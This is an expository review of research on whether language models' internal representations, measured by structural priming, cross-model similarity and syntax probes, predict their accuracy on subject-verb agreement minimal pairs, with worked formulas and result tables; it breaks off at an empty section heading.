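# Why similar internal representations may not predict task accuracy in language models: the case of subject-verb agreement

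## The agreement test and the ways of measuring what a model represents

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text. Subject-verb agreement is the rule that an English present-tense verb matches its subject in number, as in "the farmer swims" and "the farmers swim". Researchers use agreement to test how much grammar a language model has learned, because the right answer is rarely disputed but can depend on the structure of a whole sentence.

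The agreement test checks only a model's output. Other work measures how a model organises the lists of numbers it computes for words and sentences before producing that output. Researchers hope these measurements will explain what a model gets right, but studies that looked directly for such a link have mostly found little or no evidence of it. *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations* (Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen, 2019) found none in sentences with relative clauses, and *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) found almost none across 32 models. How much these results mean depends on the details of the test and of the internal measures, which differ more than one would expect from their names.

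### From words to probabilities

Most current language models are Transformers, a type of neural network. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) describes how they process text. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a fixed vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, usually 10 to 100, and each layer mixes information from other tokens into every vector. In "the farmer that the parents love", the vector at "love" can therefore carry information about the farmer as well as about loving. The vector at any layer is the model's representation of the word in its context, also called a hidden state. Much of the earlier research on agreement used LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process text word by word and update a running vector at each one. LSTMs also have hidden states.

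That last step is the readout, which turns a representation into probabilities. In its standard form it computes one score for every word in the vocabulary and rescales the scores so that they add up to 1:

p(w | C) = exp(u_w · h) / Σ_v exp(u_v · h)

Here C is the context so far, h is the final layer's vector at the end of that context, and u_w is a vector that the model has learned for the word w. The sum runs over all words v in the vocabulary. For a choice between two verb forms the sum cancels out:

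ln p(swims | C) − ln p(swim | C) = (u_swims − u_swim) · h

So this one choice depends on a single number, computed from a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers. If the result is positive, "swims" is the more likely form.

Many studies report surprisal instead of probability. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (Hu, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) defines the surprisal of a word w in context C as S(w | C) = −log₂ p(w | C). Suppose a model gives "swims" a probability of 1/32 and "swim" a probability of 1/128. The surprisals are then 5 bits and 7 bits, and the 2-bit gap means that "swims" is four times as likely. Both probabilities are small because many other words could follow, but only the comparison matters for agreement. The surprisals of the words in a sentence add up to the surprisal of the whole sentence.

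### The agreement test

Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, built a large set of test sentences from templates. One of their pairs is:

- The farmer that the parents love swims.
- *The farmer that the parents love swim.

The asterisk marks the ungrammatical version. Two sentences that differ in one respect, only one of which is grammatical, form a minimal pair. The subject of the final verb is "farmer", which is singular. The relative clause "that the parents love" modifies "farmer" and separates it from the verb. Linguists call this an object relative clause because the farmer is the object of "love". The clause contains a plural noun, "parents", so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose "swim". A noun that stands between the subject and verb and differs from the subject in number is called an attractor.

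Sentences with attractors are scarce in ordinary text. *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (Linzen, 2018) reports that 95% of subject-verb pairs in Wikipedia had no attractor between them, and only 0.25% had three or more. A model can therefore predict the average word well and still be poor at agreement in hard sentences. Linzen cites a comparison in which a model without recurrence beat a recurrent one at average word prediction but made three times as many agreement errors when there were four attractors. For this reason, researchers construct their test sentences. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) uses a template that allows zero to three attractors, with 700 pairs for each number of attractors.

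Scoring is simple. A pair counts as correct if the model gives the grammatical version the higher probability, and accuracy is the share of correct pairs:

accuracy = (pairs in which P(grammatical) > P(ungrammatical)) / (all pairs)

A coin flip would be right half the time, so chance is 50%. A score of 50% need not come from anything like a coin flip, though. Marvin and Linzen used all four combinations of singular and plural nouns, and on such a set a rule of matching the nearest noun scores exactly 50%, as does a rule of always choosing the singular verb. Marvin and Linzen found that their LSTM was right 50% of the time across object relative clauses, where people managed 85%. For sentences with an animate subject and the word "that", they broke the result down:

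| Subject | Noun in the relative clause | LSTM accuracy | Human accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singular | Singular | 83% | 96% |
| Singular | Plural | 51% | 90% |
| Plural | Singular | 18% | 77% |
| Plural | Plural | 50% | 80% |

The LSTM leaned towards singular verbs, and the singular attractor made the lean much worse. None of that is visible in the average.

The best-known collection of minimal pairs is the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, or *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019). It contains 67 sets of 1,000 generated English pairs, covering 12 grammatical phenomena, and six of the sets concern subject-verb agreement. GPT-2, a Transformer released by OpenAI in 2019, scored 89.0% on those six, while individual human judges scored 90.9%. The scores were close partly because some items were easy. GPT-2 scored 22 points lower on sentences with an attractor than on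 sentences without one.

A model's score can depend on which probabilities researchers compare and which verbs they test. Some researchers compare only the probabilities of the two verb forms, given the words before them, while BLiMP compares those of whole sentences. Under the whole-sentence method, a model could get "the cats are numerous" right because "numerous" is much more likely after "are" than after "is". Warstadt and colleagues found that the two methods mostly give similar results, but one of their models, Transformer-XL, did much worse on agreement when they scored whole sentences. Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, found that models scored up to 40% better on verbs that were likely in the context, and concluded that the usual test overstates how well models can conjugate an arbitrary verb.

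Accuracy also doesn't measure how much more likely the model makes the correct verb. A model scores the same on a pair whether it makes "swims" slightly more likely than "swim" or a thousand times more likely. Some studies therefore also report the average difference in log probability within pairs, which can fall well before the model's preferred verb changes in any pair.

### How well current models do

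*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) is the broadest overview, a systematic review of 337 articles that appeared up to July 2025. On BLiMP, the median model scored above 85% in every category of agreement. The average over the whole benchmark was 72%, so agreement is one of its easier parts. These figures probably understate what recent models can do, because 58% of the results in the review come from BERT, a Google model from 2018, and its variants.

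Newer models come close to a perfect score in English. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) tested agreement in 101 languages with pairs made from real sentences. The largest versions tested of Llama 3, Gemma 3, OLMo 2, Qwen 3 and other model families scored between 96.0% and 99.5% on the English pairs. Nested sentences are no longer reliably difficult either. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes results in which a large model outperforms humans on almost all the nested agreement structures tested.

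Attractors still narrowed the gap between the right and the wrong form in the two best models that Jumelet and colleagues tested. Accuracy also drops in languages with little text online. Llama 3 70B averaged 97.8% on the most common tenth of the languages and 81.1% on the least common 60%. But recent models differ by only a few percentage points in English, so researchers have little variation to use in explaining why one does better than another.

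### Three internal measures

Studies of what models represent use the word "similarity" for two quite different comparisons, and readers easily confuse both with probing accuracy.

| Measure | What goes in | What comes out | Expected link to agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity between two sentence types | One model and two sets of sentences with different structures | A score of how alike the model's representations of the two structures are | A model that groups sentences by abstract structure should choose the right verb more often |
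| Similarity between two models | Two models and one set of sentences | A score of how alike the two models' representations of those sentences are | Models with similar representations should get similar sentences right |
| Probing accuracy | One model and sentences labelled for some property | The share of labels that a small added classifier recovers on new sentences | A model whose representations reveal more grammar should make fewer grammatical errors |

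Prasad and colleagues measured similarity between sentence types. They took a trained model, trained it a little further on sentences of one type, and recorded how far surprisal fell on sentences of another type. If training on one structure makes the other less surprising, the model presumably represents the two in a related way. For example, "the farmer that the parents love" and "the farmer the parents love" both put a clause between a subject and its verb. A model that represents them similarly could be expected to apply what it has learned about agreement in one to the other. The score measures a change in the model's output probabilities after extra training, so it gives indirect evidence about the representations without comparing the vectors themselves.

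To compare two models' representations, a researcher runs the same sentences through both and records the vectors in two tables, with a row for each sentence and a column for each unit of the network. The columns of one table don't correspond to those of the other, and the tables may differ in width. A score such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1, therefore measures whether sentences that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of such scores, separates representational similarity, which concerns the layers inside, from functional similarity, which concerns the outputs. Agreement accuracy is cruder than either, since two models can both score 80% and fail on different sentences. A high similarity score doesn't show that either model performs well, and it supports a prediction about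 one model's accuracy only when the other's is already known.

A probe is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains on a model's representations without changing the model. For the farmer sentence, a simple probe would take the vector at "love", the last word before the verb, and output "singular" or "plural" for the subject. If it is right on 95% of sentences that were not in its training data, the subject's number can be recovered from that vector. Probes can also recover much more than one feature, and Agarwal and colleagues trained theirs to recover the grammatical tree of the whole sentence. A probe's score always depends on both the model and the probe, and the model does not use the probe to predict words.

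### The inference under test

All three measures are based on roughly the same assumption, that accuracy should be higher when the representation is better organised. For similarity between models, "better organised" has to mean "more like a model that is known to do well". The assumption is reasonable but holds only under three conditions.

1. The measure captures the property that decides the answer. In the farmer sentence that property is the number of "farmer", in a form still available when the verb is due. A score over whole sentences also reflects vocabulary, length and topic. And a model could separate relative clauses from other sentences very neatly while losing track of which noun is the subject.

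2. The readout uses that property. Graichen and colleagues stress that recovering a feature from a representation does not show that the model's predictions depend on it. In terms of the formula above, the number of the subject has to change the value of (u_swims − u_swim) · h. A probe may pick it up from some other part of h that has no effect on that value.

3. Nothing else limits accuracy. The LSTM of Marvin and Linzen was always right on "is" and "are" in the simplest sentences, with one noun and no attractor, but only 60% right on "swims". Such a model could represent relative clauses perfectly and still do badly on the farmer sentence, because its trouble is with the verb. Jumelet and colleagues found a similar nuisance in newer models, which more often go wrong when the correct verb form splits into more tokens than the incorrect one.

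If any of these conditions fails, the internal measure may not correlate with accuracy, and the missing correlation alone is not enough to identify which condition failed. A correlation also needs careful interpretation. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the general quality of a model's hidden states affects both how well a probe works and how well the model does on minimal pairs. The two scores could therefore rise together across models even if the grammatical structure that the probe recovers had no influence on the choice of verb.

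## Relative clauses: similarity between sentence types set against agreement accuracy

Object relative clauses (RCs) are infrequent in English, so a language model's training data contains few sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject across one. Other RCs also separate subjects from their verbs, as "that loves the parents" does in "the farmer that loves the parents swims". A model that treated all RCs as one kind of structure could learn the agreement rule from all of them, rather than from only the few examples with object RCs. Prasad and colleagues therefore predicted that a model would be more accurate at agreement across object RCs if it represented them more like other RCs.

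The prediction fitted Marvin and Linzen's finding a year earlier that their LSTM did better with subject relative clauses, like the one above, than with object relative clauses. Prasad and colleagues tested the prediction with a measure of similarity between sentence types that they had adapted from psychology.

### Measuring similarity by priming

People who have read sentences like "The boy threw the ball to the dog" come to expect "The lawyer sent the letter to the client" more than "The lawyer sent the client the letter". Psychologists call this structural priming. The first two sentences share a structure but no nouns or verbs, so the effect suggests that people represent the structure separately from the words. The effect grows as people read more sentences with the same structure.

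For a language model, a little extra training takes the place of reading. Prasad and colleagues used 20 sentences of structure X for the training and 50 sentences of structure Y, with no nouns or verbs in common with the first 20, for the test. The raw score is the fall in surprisal:

A(Y | X) = Surp(Y) before training on X − Surp(Y) after training on X

Surp(Y) is the average surprisal of all the words in the test sentences. A(Y | X) is positive if training on X made Y more predictable, and zero if it made no difference.

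The raw score favours difficult structures, because a structure that starts out very surprising has more room to improve. Prasad and colleagues corrected for this with a linear regression:

A(Y | X) = β₀ + β₁ · Surp(Y) + ε

Here Surp(Y) is the surprisal before the extra training, measured from its average over all sentences. They then subtracted the part that it predicts, which leaves the adaptation effect:

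AE(Y | X) = A(Y | X) − β₁ · Surp(Y)

Adaptation effects are still hard to compare across models. A model with more training behind it has firmer expectations, and 20 sentences will change them less. To get around this, Prasad and colleagues used a ratio:

D(RC, non-RC) = (average AE on other types of RC) / (average AE on sentences without an RC)

They describe D as a distance between sentences with relative clauses (RCs) and other sentences. A value of 1 means that training on one type of RC helps with other types no more than it helps with sentences that have no RC. A higher value means that sentences with RCs cluster together.

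The numbers below are invented to show the calculation for a model after extra training on object RCs. The calculation uses assumed values of 7 bits per word for average initial surprisal and 0.1 for β₁.

| Test sentences | Surprisal before | Surprisal after | A | Correction | AE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other types of RC | 8.0 | 7.2 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| No RC | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.6 |

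D is 0.7 / 0.6, or about 1.17. Without the correction, the raw scores would have given 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, so most of the apparent clustering in this example came from the relative clauses being harder to begin with.

### How the models grouped the sentences

Prasad and colleagues wrote templates for seven structures and filled them with nearly the same words:

| Structure | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Unreduced object RC | The conspiracy that the employee welcomed divided the country. |
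| Reduced object RC | The conspiracy the employee welcomed divided the country. |
| Unreduced passive RC | The conspiracy that was welcomed by the employee divided the country. |
| Reduced passive RC | The conspiracy welcomed by the employee divided the country. |
| Active subject RC | The employee that welcomed the conspiracy searched the buildings. |
| Coordination, matched to object and passive RCs | The conspiracy welcomed the employee and divided the country. |
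| Coordination, matched to subject RCs | The employee welcomed the conspiracy and searched the buildings. |

The coordination sentences join two verbs with "and" and contain no RC, so they serve as the comparison group. The templates added adjectives and adverbs at random and made some nouns plural to stop a model from learning that the third word is "that" or that sentences have nine words.

The models were 75 LSTMs from earlier work by van Schijndel and colleagues. They came in five sizes, from 100 to 1,600 units per layer, and were trained on 2, 10 or 20 million tokens. Each combination of size and token count had five models, each trained on a different portion of Wikipedia.

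Each structure primed itself most strongly, meaning that extra training on any of the seven lowered surprisal more for new sentences of that structure than for the other six. Reduced RCs also primed other reduced RCs, and passive RCs primed other passive RCs, with a slightly larger effect for the passive. Training on one type of RC lowered surprisal more for other types of RC than for coordination. Prasad and colleagues concluded that the models organised these sentences in a hierarchy that linguists would recognise.

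But the top level of that hierarchy was weak. In the statistical analysis, the coefficient for testing on the same structure instead of a different one was between 0.100 and 0.256, depending on the structure. The coefficient for testing on other RCs instead of coordination was only 0.038. The prediction about agreement relied on that small difference.

### The test against agreement accuracy

Prasad and colleagues took agreement accuracy from Marvin and Linzen's test sentences and fitted a regression for each structure:

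accuracy = b₀ + b₁ · D(RC, non-RC) + b₂ · layer size + b₃ · corpus size + error

If models that group relative clauses together are better at agreement, b₁ should be positive. With the two size terms included, b₁ is a comparison between models of similar size and training.

| Structure | Coefficient of D | Standard error | p | Coefficient of layer size | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unreduced object RC | −0.007 | 0.098 | 0.947 | 0.057 | below 0.0000001 |
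| Reduced object RC | −0.084 | 0.113 | 0.465 | 0.013 | 0.018 |
| Active subject RC | −0.215 | 0.204 | 0.297 | 0.089 | below 0.0000001 |
| Coordination | −0.125 | 0.110 | 0.259 | 0.023 | 0.014 |

The p-value is the probability of getting a coefficient at least this far from zero if D and accuracy were unrelated. None of the four is close to the usual threshold of 0.05. All four coefficients are negative, the opposite of the prediction, but I would not read much into the sign because each is within about one standard error of zero and the four regressions use the same 75 models. The standard errors are also large enough that there could be a real effect in either direction.

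Layer size did predict accuracy. For unreduced object RCs, accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in layer size (about 550 units). The models therefore differed systematically in accuracy, and D did not account for these differences.

Corpus size gives another hint that the clustering of RCs and agreement accuracy are separate. Models with more training text had lower values of D (coefficient −0.011, p = 0.00002), meaning weaker clustering of RCs. But corpus size had no detectable effect on agreement accuracy for any of the three types of RC in the table, and accuracy on the coordination sentences rose with corpus size.

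### Why the correlation might be missing

Prasad and colleagues suggested that the similarity between object RCs and other RCs may have been too weak to help, or that the models may not use it when they predict a verb. They proposed building models biased towards treating all RCs alike. If agreement accuracy rose in these models, the similarity had probably been too weak before, and if it did not, the models were probably not using it. In 2021 Prasad, Linzen and other colleagues took a more direct approach by altering a model's representations of RCs and measuring the effect on agreement.

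Another, less interesting possibility is that D did not measure what the prediction was about. RCs all contain a gap, an empty position that the noun before the clause would normally fill. In "the farmer that the parents love", the gap comes after "love". No single word marks the gap in all RCs, so a model that groups RCs together seems to have learned something abstract.

To check this, Prasad and colleagues repeated the procedure with models that had no training before the 20 sentences. Trained models showed more clustering than these untrained ones on two other versions of D, one for sentences with the same type of RC and one for sentences that matched in reduction. On D(RC, non-RC), the untrained models showed just as much clustering. Prasad and colleagues suspected that this was because of the word "and", which appears in every coordination sentence and in none of the RC sentences. After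 20 sentences without "and", a model would give the word a low probability, and so would predict coordination sentences less well than sentences with a new kind of RC.

Prasad and colleagues compared D(RC, non-RC) with agreement accuracy. If this score mostly reflects the absence of "and", there was little reason to expect it to predict accuracy.

The example sentences are all in the past tense, and past-tense verbs such as "welcomed" and "divided" have the same form for singular and plural subjects. The extra training therefore contained almost nothing about agreement, apart from "was" and "were" in the passive clauses, so a model with no grasp of agreement could get a high value of D.

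In one way, priming suits the prediction better than a comparison of hidden states would. The prediction is about learning that carries over from one type of RC to another, and A(Y | X) measures this transfer. But it measures transfer across all the words in a sentence. A closer test would train a model on present-tense subject RCs and measure the change in its agreement accuracy on object RCs.

Priming is also only indirect evidence about hidden states, because the extra training can change any of a model's weights, including those of the readout. If the 20 sentences make "that" more likely after a noun, the change could come entirely from the readout's vector for "that", with the hidden states unchanged. Two structures could therefore prime each other even if their hidden states are far apart, or prime each other only weakly even if their hidden states are close together. The 2019 result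 does not show whether models whose vectors for object RCs are closer to those for other RCs are better at agreement.

### Priming in models without syntax

Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, asked whether a model needs any syntax to produce these results. They first tried an n-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of word sequences, here up to four words long. Such a model cannot represent a clause, but it still showed priming. For six of the seven structures, training on a structure improved its predictions of new sentences with that structure more than its predictions of other sentences. Priming was also slightly stronger between sentences that matched in both voice and reduction (0.610) than between sentences that matched in neither (0.572).

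They then returned to the LSTMs and scrambled the words in each of the 20 training sentences but not in the test sentences. Six of the seven structures again primed themselves, and training on scrambled RCs helped other RCs more than it helped coordination. With the word order gone, only the choice of words can explain this. The training and test sentences shared no nouns or verbs, but the templates had to make sense, so verbs that fit one type of sentence are probably used similarly in ordinary text too.

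Both baselines produced smaller effects than the original study, and the effects in the n-gram model were about ten times smaller than those in the scrambled test. Kodner and Gupta objected that the original study had set no minimum size for a meaningful effect, so either baseline would have passed. They suspected that word order and word choice together explained the entire original result, but they did not show this.

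Because of the difference in size, Bhattacharya and van Schijndel (2020) kept the method but added a better baseline in *Filler-gaps that neural networks fail to generalize*. They measured how much more priming normal sentences produced than scrambled ones. They used five LSTMs trained on 80 million tokens and a wider range of sentences with gaps, such as "What does Leslie like?", where "what" fills the gap after "like".

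Their question was close to the first explanation above, that models may learn abstract rules but represent them too weakly to affect what they predict. If so, priming might detect a rule that behavioural tests miss. Acceptable and unacceptable sentences with a filler primed each other more than the scrambled baseline did, so the models seemed to have a general representation of a filler that needs a gap. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) later changed a model's internal states and also found substantial overlap between such constructions. The mismatch that Prasad and colleagues were looking for, between what models represent and what they predict, may therefore well exist, even if their comparison with coordination was a poor way to find it.

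Bhattacharya and van Schijndel tested four rules that linguists have proposed about where gaps may occur, and only one produced the expected priming. It concerns questions that begin with a phrase like "which book" instead of "what". People find "Which book did Will ask why John read?" awkward but better than "What did Will ask why John read?". Sentences with "which" primed each other, so a priming score alone would suggest that the models had learned something about them. But the models' surprisal was higher for the "which" questions than for the "what" questions, the reverse of the human preference.

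This is a second case in which priming similarity did not lead to the right behaviour, but the evidence is not very clean. The shared word "which" could explain the priming. "Which book" also adds a hard-to-predict noun, which could raise the sentence's average surprisal whether or not the model has learned the rule.

### Priming in Transformers

Later studies mostly leave the model's weights alone and put the prime in its context. Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, placed one sentence before another and measured:

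PE(X) = log P(T_X | P_X) − log P(T_X | P_Y)

T_X is a target sentence with structure X, such as "The professor sent the tea to the band". P_X is a prime with the same structure ("A pilot bought a pie for an attorney"), and P_Y expresses the meaning of P_X in a different structure ("A pilot bought an attorney a pie"). Both terms use the same target, so there is no need to correct for how surprising the target is without a prime.

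Sinclair and colleagues chose this measure partly because they distrusted the 2019 correction, a linear regression that assumes the raw effect rises in a straight line with initial surprisal and the scatter around that line is constant. Neither assumption held in their experiments. They tested other models and structures, so this doesn't show that the RC results are wrong. But D is a ratio of two corrected scores, and any error in the correction would affect it.

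Most of the Transformers tested showed some priming for most structures. Only the two largest versions of GPT-2 showed it for all four structures, which were active, passive, and the two orders in "sent the tea to the band" and "sent the band the tea". In GPT-2 Large, the matching prime made the target more likely in 60.5% to 81.0% of cases across the structures, where chance is 50%. Larger models did not consistently do better. For one pair of structures, the largest version of DialoGPT, which is GPT-2 trained further on conversations, had a bias that the smaller versions lacked.

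The worry about individual words also applied to Transformers. Priming was much stronger when the target repeated words from the prime, and for two of the four structures, repeating function words such as "the" strengthened it most, though these words matter little for priming in people. Nonsensical primes, such as "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate", removed or reversed priming for two structures. Some of the priming seemed to be structural, since it persisted when the prime and target had noun phrases of different complexity.

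Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, found more lopsided results in Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral. Only 26% to 38% of their items showed priming in both directions. For the rest, the effect tended to be positive for one structure and negative for the other. This is partly due to how priming is calculated. "The girl gave the ball to the boy" and "The girl gave the boy the ball" begin with the same four words. If one prime makes those words more likely than the other prime does, the difference raises the measured effect for one structure and lowers it equally for the other, even though those words don't distinguish the two structures.

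In the chat version of Llama 2, counting only the words after that point weakened the negative correlation between the two scores from −0.76 to −0.52. A priming score can evidently change a good deal depending on which words are counted. The 2019 study averaged over whole sentences, although agreement depends on one verb.

Priming also affects the text that models write. Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, had seven models read a prime and then finish a new sentence that began, for example, "The student sent the". All seven produced a given structure more often after a prime with that structure than after no prime or a prime with an unrelated or competing structure. Reusing a noun from the prime generally strengthened the effect. A classifier labelled the completions and matched human labels in 86% to 90% of the cases checked, so some of the labels are wrong.

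These scores all come from model outputs, but Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, connected priming to hidden states in three Llama models. They gave a model several sentences that shared a verb and a structure, recorded the hidden state at the verb of the last one, and averaged over ten such sequences. They then added this average to the model's hidden state at the verb of a new, unprimed sentence. In the 40-layer model they describe in detail, vectors from layer 15 onwards shifted the model's preference towards the primed structure for all 22 verbs tested. A hidden state can therefore carry at least part of a priming effect, which makes priming more credible as a measure of representations.

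Zhou and colleagues also found a result that resembles Prasad and colleagues' second explanation. When Llama models read primes in the ordinary way, an unexpected prime has a stronger effect than an expected one. The added vectors did not reproduce this pattern, even though they contained information about how unexpected the prime was. Editing that information shifted the model's preferences as expected, so it could influence the output, but adding the vector was not enough to make the model use it in the normal way. The result applies only to vectors taken at the verb, and Zhou and colleagues warn that their measure of unexpectedness overlaps with the structure of the prime.

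### Priming and accuracy during training

Few later priming studies also measure grammatical accuracy. One exception is *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models*, in which Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained 16 small GPT-2 models, each on English and one other language. Each model trained on only its first language for the first half of training, then on either a mixture of both languages or only the second. At regular intervals, they measured whether a sentence in one language primed the same structure in the other, and tested the model's English on BLiMP.

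In a model trained first on Dutch and then on a mixture of Dutch and English, priming appeared as English accuracy jumped. In another model, trained first on English and then only on Dutch, English accuracy fell as the model forgot English, but priming between the languages emerged and stayed fairly high. This contrast between falling accuracy and persistent priming was less clear with other languages, and with Polish and Greek the priming did not last.

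This comparison is less direct than the one in 2019. BLiMP covers much more than agreement, and Arnett and colleagues followed individual models over time instead of comparing many finished ones. For the model whose English had deteriorated, the primes were in English and the targets were in Dutch, which it was still learning. It may have kept enough English to recognise the structure of a prime while losing the finer distinctions that BLiMP tests. Priming between Dutch and English is a fairly robust finding, and *Beetle* (2026) replicated it in models with much less training data. But sentences in a language can evidently prime others even when the model is not good at that language's grammar.

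## Syntax probes set against minimal-pair accuracy in 32 models

Priming scores come from a model's output, but Agarwal and colleagues measured hidden states directly. They trained probes to recover a sentence's grammatical tree from these states, then checked whether the models whose trees were easier to recover also did better on BLiMP.

The researchers tested 32 Transformers, all from 2024 or earlier, with 14 million to 8 billion parameters. Twenty-one are decoders such as GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, which predict each word from the words before it. Seven are encoders such as RoBERTa, which use the words on both sides, and four are versions of T5, which has both an encoder and a decoder. Encoders don't give a sentence a probability in the ordinary way, so the researchers hid each word in turn and added up the log probabilities of the hidden words. They did the same for T5.

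### How a structural probe recovers a tree

A dependency tree links every word to the word it depends on, except for the main verb, which sits at the top. One of the BLiMP sentences that Agarwal and colleagues use as an example is "The guests who conceal every waiter donate." Its tree has six links, or edges:

- guests – donate
- the – guests
- conceal – guests
- who – conceal
- waiter – conceal
- every – waiter

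The distance between two words in the tree is the number of edges on the path between them. "Guests" is one edge from "donate", although four words come between them. "Waiter" is right next to "donate" in the sentence but three edges away in the tree.

John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced the structural probe in 2019 to find these distances in a model's vectors. (Manning also worked on the 32-model study, so the criticism comes partly from one of the method's inventors.) It works as follows:

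1. Run a sentence through the model and record the vector h_i of each word i at one layer.
2. Multiply every vector by the same matrix B, which here produces a vector of 256 numbers.
3. Compute the squared distance between each pair of words, D_ij = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖².
4. Adjust B over thousands of sentences with known trees until D_ij is as close as possible to the tree distance between words i and j.
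5. For a new sentence, join the words into the tree whose edges have the smallest total D. Mathematicians call this the minimum spanning tree.

The distances are squared because of Pythagoras' theorem. Suppose each edge of the tree is a vector of length 1, at right angles to all the others. Two words three edges apart are then √3 apart in space, so their squared distance is 3.

The probe's score is the share of edges in the correct tree that also appear in the probe's tree. Its technical name is the undirected unlabeled attachment score, or UUAS. Here is an invented example for the three pairs that matter most in the sentence above:

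| Pair | Positions apart in the sentence | Distance in the tree | Distance from the probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| guests, donate | 5 | 1 | 2.1 |
| conceal, donate | 3 | 2 | 2.4 |
| waiter, donate | 1 | 3 | 1.6 |

If the probe gets every other edge right, it only has to attach "donate", which it links to "waiter" because that distance is the shortest. The resulting tree has five of the six correct edges and scores 83%, but the missing edge is the only one that identifies the noun the verb has to agree with.

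Agarwal and colleagues trained their probes on 39,831 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text, with trees from an automatic parser. For each model, they trained one probe per layer and kept the one that scored best on other newspaper sentences. In most models, the best probe came from the first half of the layers. To reduce the influence of word meaning, they first subtracted from each hidden state the word's starting vector, which is the same in every context.

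### Two variants and a control

A single negative result could be due to the probe's design, so the researchers tried two more probes. The orthogonal structural probe replaces the matrix B with a rotation and a scaling factor for each dimension, which makes it less likely to memorise the training trees. The head-word probe identifies the word that each word depends on (its head), so it must recover the direction of every edge. Its score is the share of words whose head it identifies correctly.

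The general quality of a model's hidden states could raise both probe scores and BLiMP accuracy, so they also used a control probe with no syntax in its target. This probe is trained to predict the distance between two words in GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence. The two words always have the same part of speech, such as two singular nouns, so that the probe can't do well just by telling nouns from verbs.

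To check that the control ignores context, they had GPT-4o write 10 sentences for each of 500 words. A word's hidden states varied from sentence to sentence but became nearly identical after the control probe's transformation. The control is still a rather narrow stand-in for general quality, because it measures how well a model's vectors preserve word meaning, and a model could be good at this but poor at combining words.

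### Results across models

For each probe, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a regression with one data point per model:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ · probe score + error

They then added the control score as another predictor to see whether β₁ changed. They repeated this for all of BLiMP and for each of 13 grammatical phenomena. The table gives β₁ for each probe on its own, with p-values in brackets. The control probe in the table is the one from the structural probe's layers.

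| Probe | Whole benchmark | Subject-verb agreement | Anaphor agreement | Irregular forms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structural | 0.133 (0.117) | −0.108 (1.0) | 0.165 (0.019) | −0.046 (1.0) |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 (0.157) | −0.119 (1.0) | 0.173 (0.002) | −0.093 (1.0) |
| Head-word | 0.000 (0.998) | −0.205 (1.0) | 0.102 (1.0) | −0.120 (1.0) |
| Control | 0.127 (0.165) | −0.343 (0.178) | 0.025 (1.0) | 0.287 (0.009) |

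On the whole benchmark, the coefficient is 0.133, so a model with a tree score 10 percentage points higher would be about 1.3 points more accurate. The relationship is not significant. The models' accuracy ranged from roughly 78% to 86%, but the regression explains little of this variation. Its adjusted R², the share of variation explained after adjusting for the number of predictors, is only 0.049. Adding the control to the regression lowers the coefficient to 0.109.

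For subject-verb agreement, all three syntax probes have negative coefficients, and the structural probe's adjusted R² is 0.007. Its p-value of 1.0 is less decisive than it looks because it has been corrected for testing 13 phenomena. At a threshold of 0.05, 13 independent tests would have a 49% chance of producing at least one false positive, so Agarwal and colleagues multiplied the smallest p-value by 13, the next by 12 and so on, with a ceiling of 1. Working back from the adjusted R² gives an uncorrected p-value of about 0.28, which is still far from significant, although a regression on 32 models could easily miss a modest relationship.

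Anaphor agreement is the only phenomenon for which any of the syntax probes gave a significant result. In pairs like "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself", the pronoun has to match the noun it refers to. Scores on the structural probe explain 27% of the variation in accuracy between models, and scores on the orthogonal probe explain 36%. But accuracy varied little, since it was about 93% or higher in every model.

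Agarwal and colleagues suspect that even this correlation is spurious. The control probe, which has no syntactic target, significantly predicted accuracy on irregular forms (whether a sentence needs "broke" or "broken", for example), with an adjusted R² of 0.299. They argue that if an unrelated probe can predict accuracy on one of 13 phenomena, a single success for a syntax probe is weak evidence of a real relationship.

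This argument is reasonable but not conclusive. Irregular forms depend heavily on knowledge of individual words, which is roughly what the control measures, so it may not be a coincidence that the control predicts accuracy on them. The control didn't predict accuracy on anaphor agreement, and adding it to that regression left the structural probe's coefficient almost unchanged, at 0.168. The relationship between the structural probe and anaphor agreement might therefore be real, but it doesn't extend to subject-verb agreement, where one would expect tree structure to matter at least as much.

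The head-word probe's score is unrelated to accuracy on the benchmark. However, the control from the same layers, which measures word meaning rather than grammar, is a significant but weak predictor of accuracy (p = 0.031, adjusted R² = 0.117).

### Results for individual sentences

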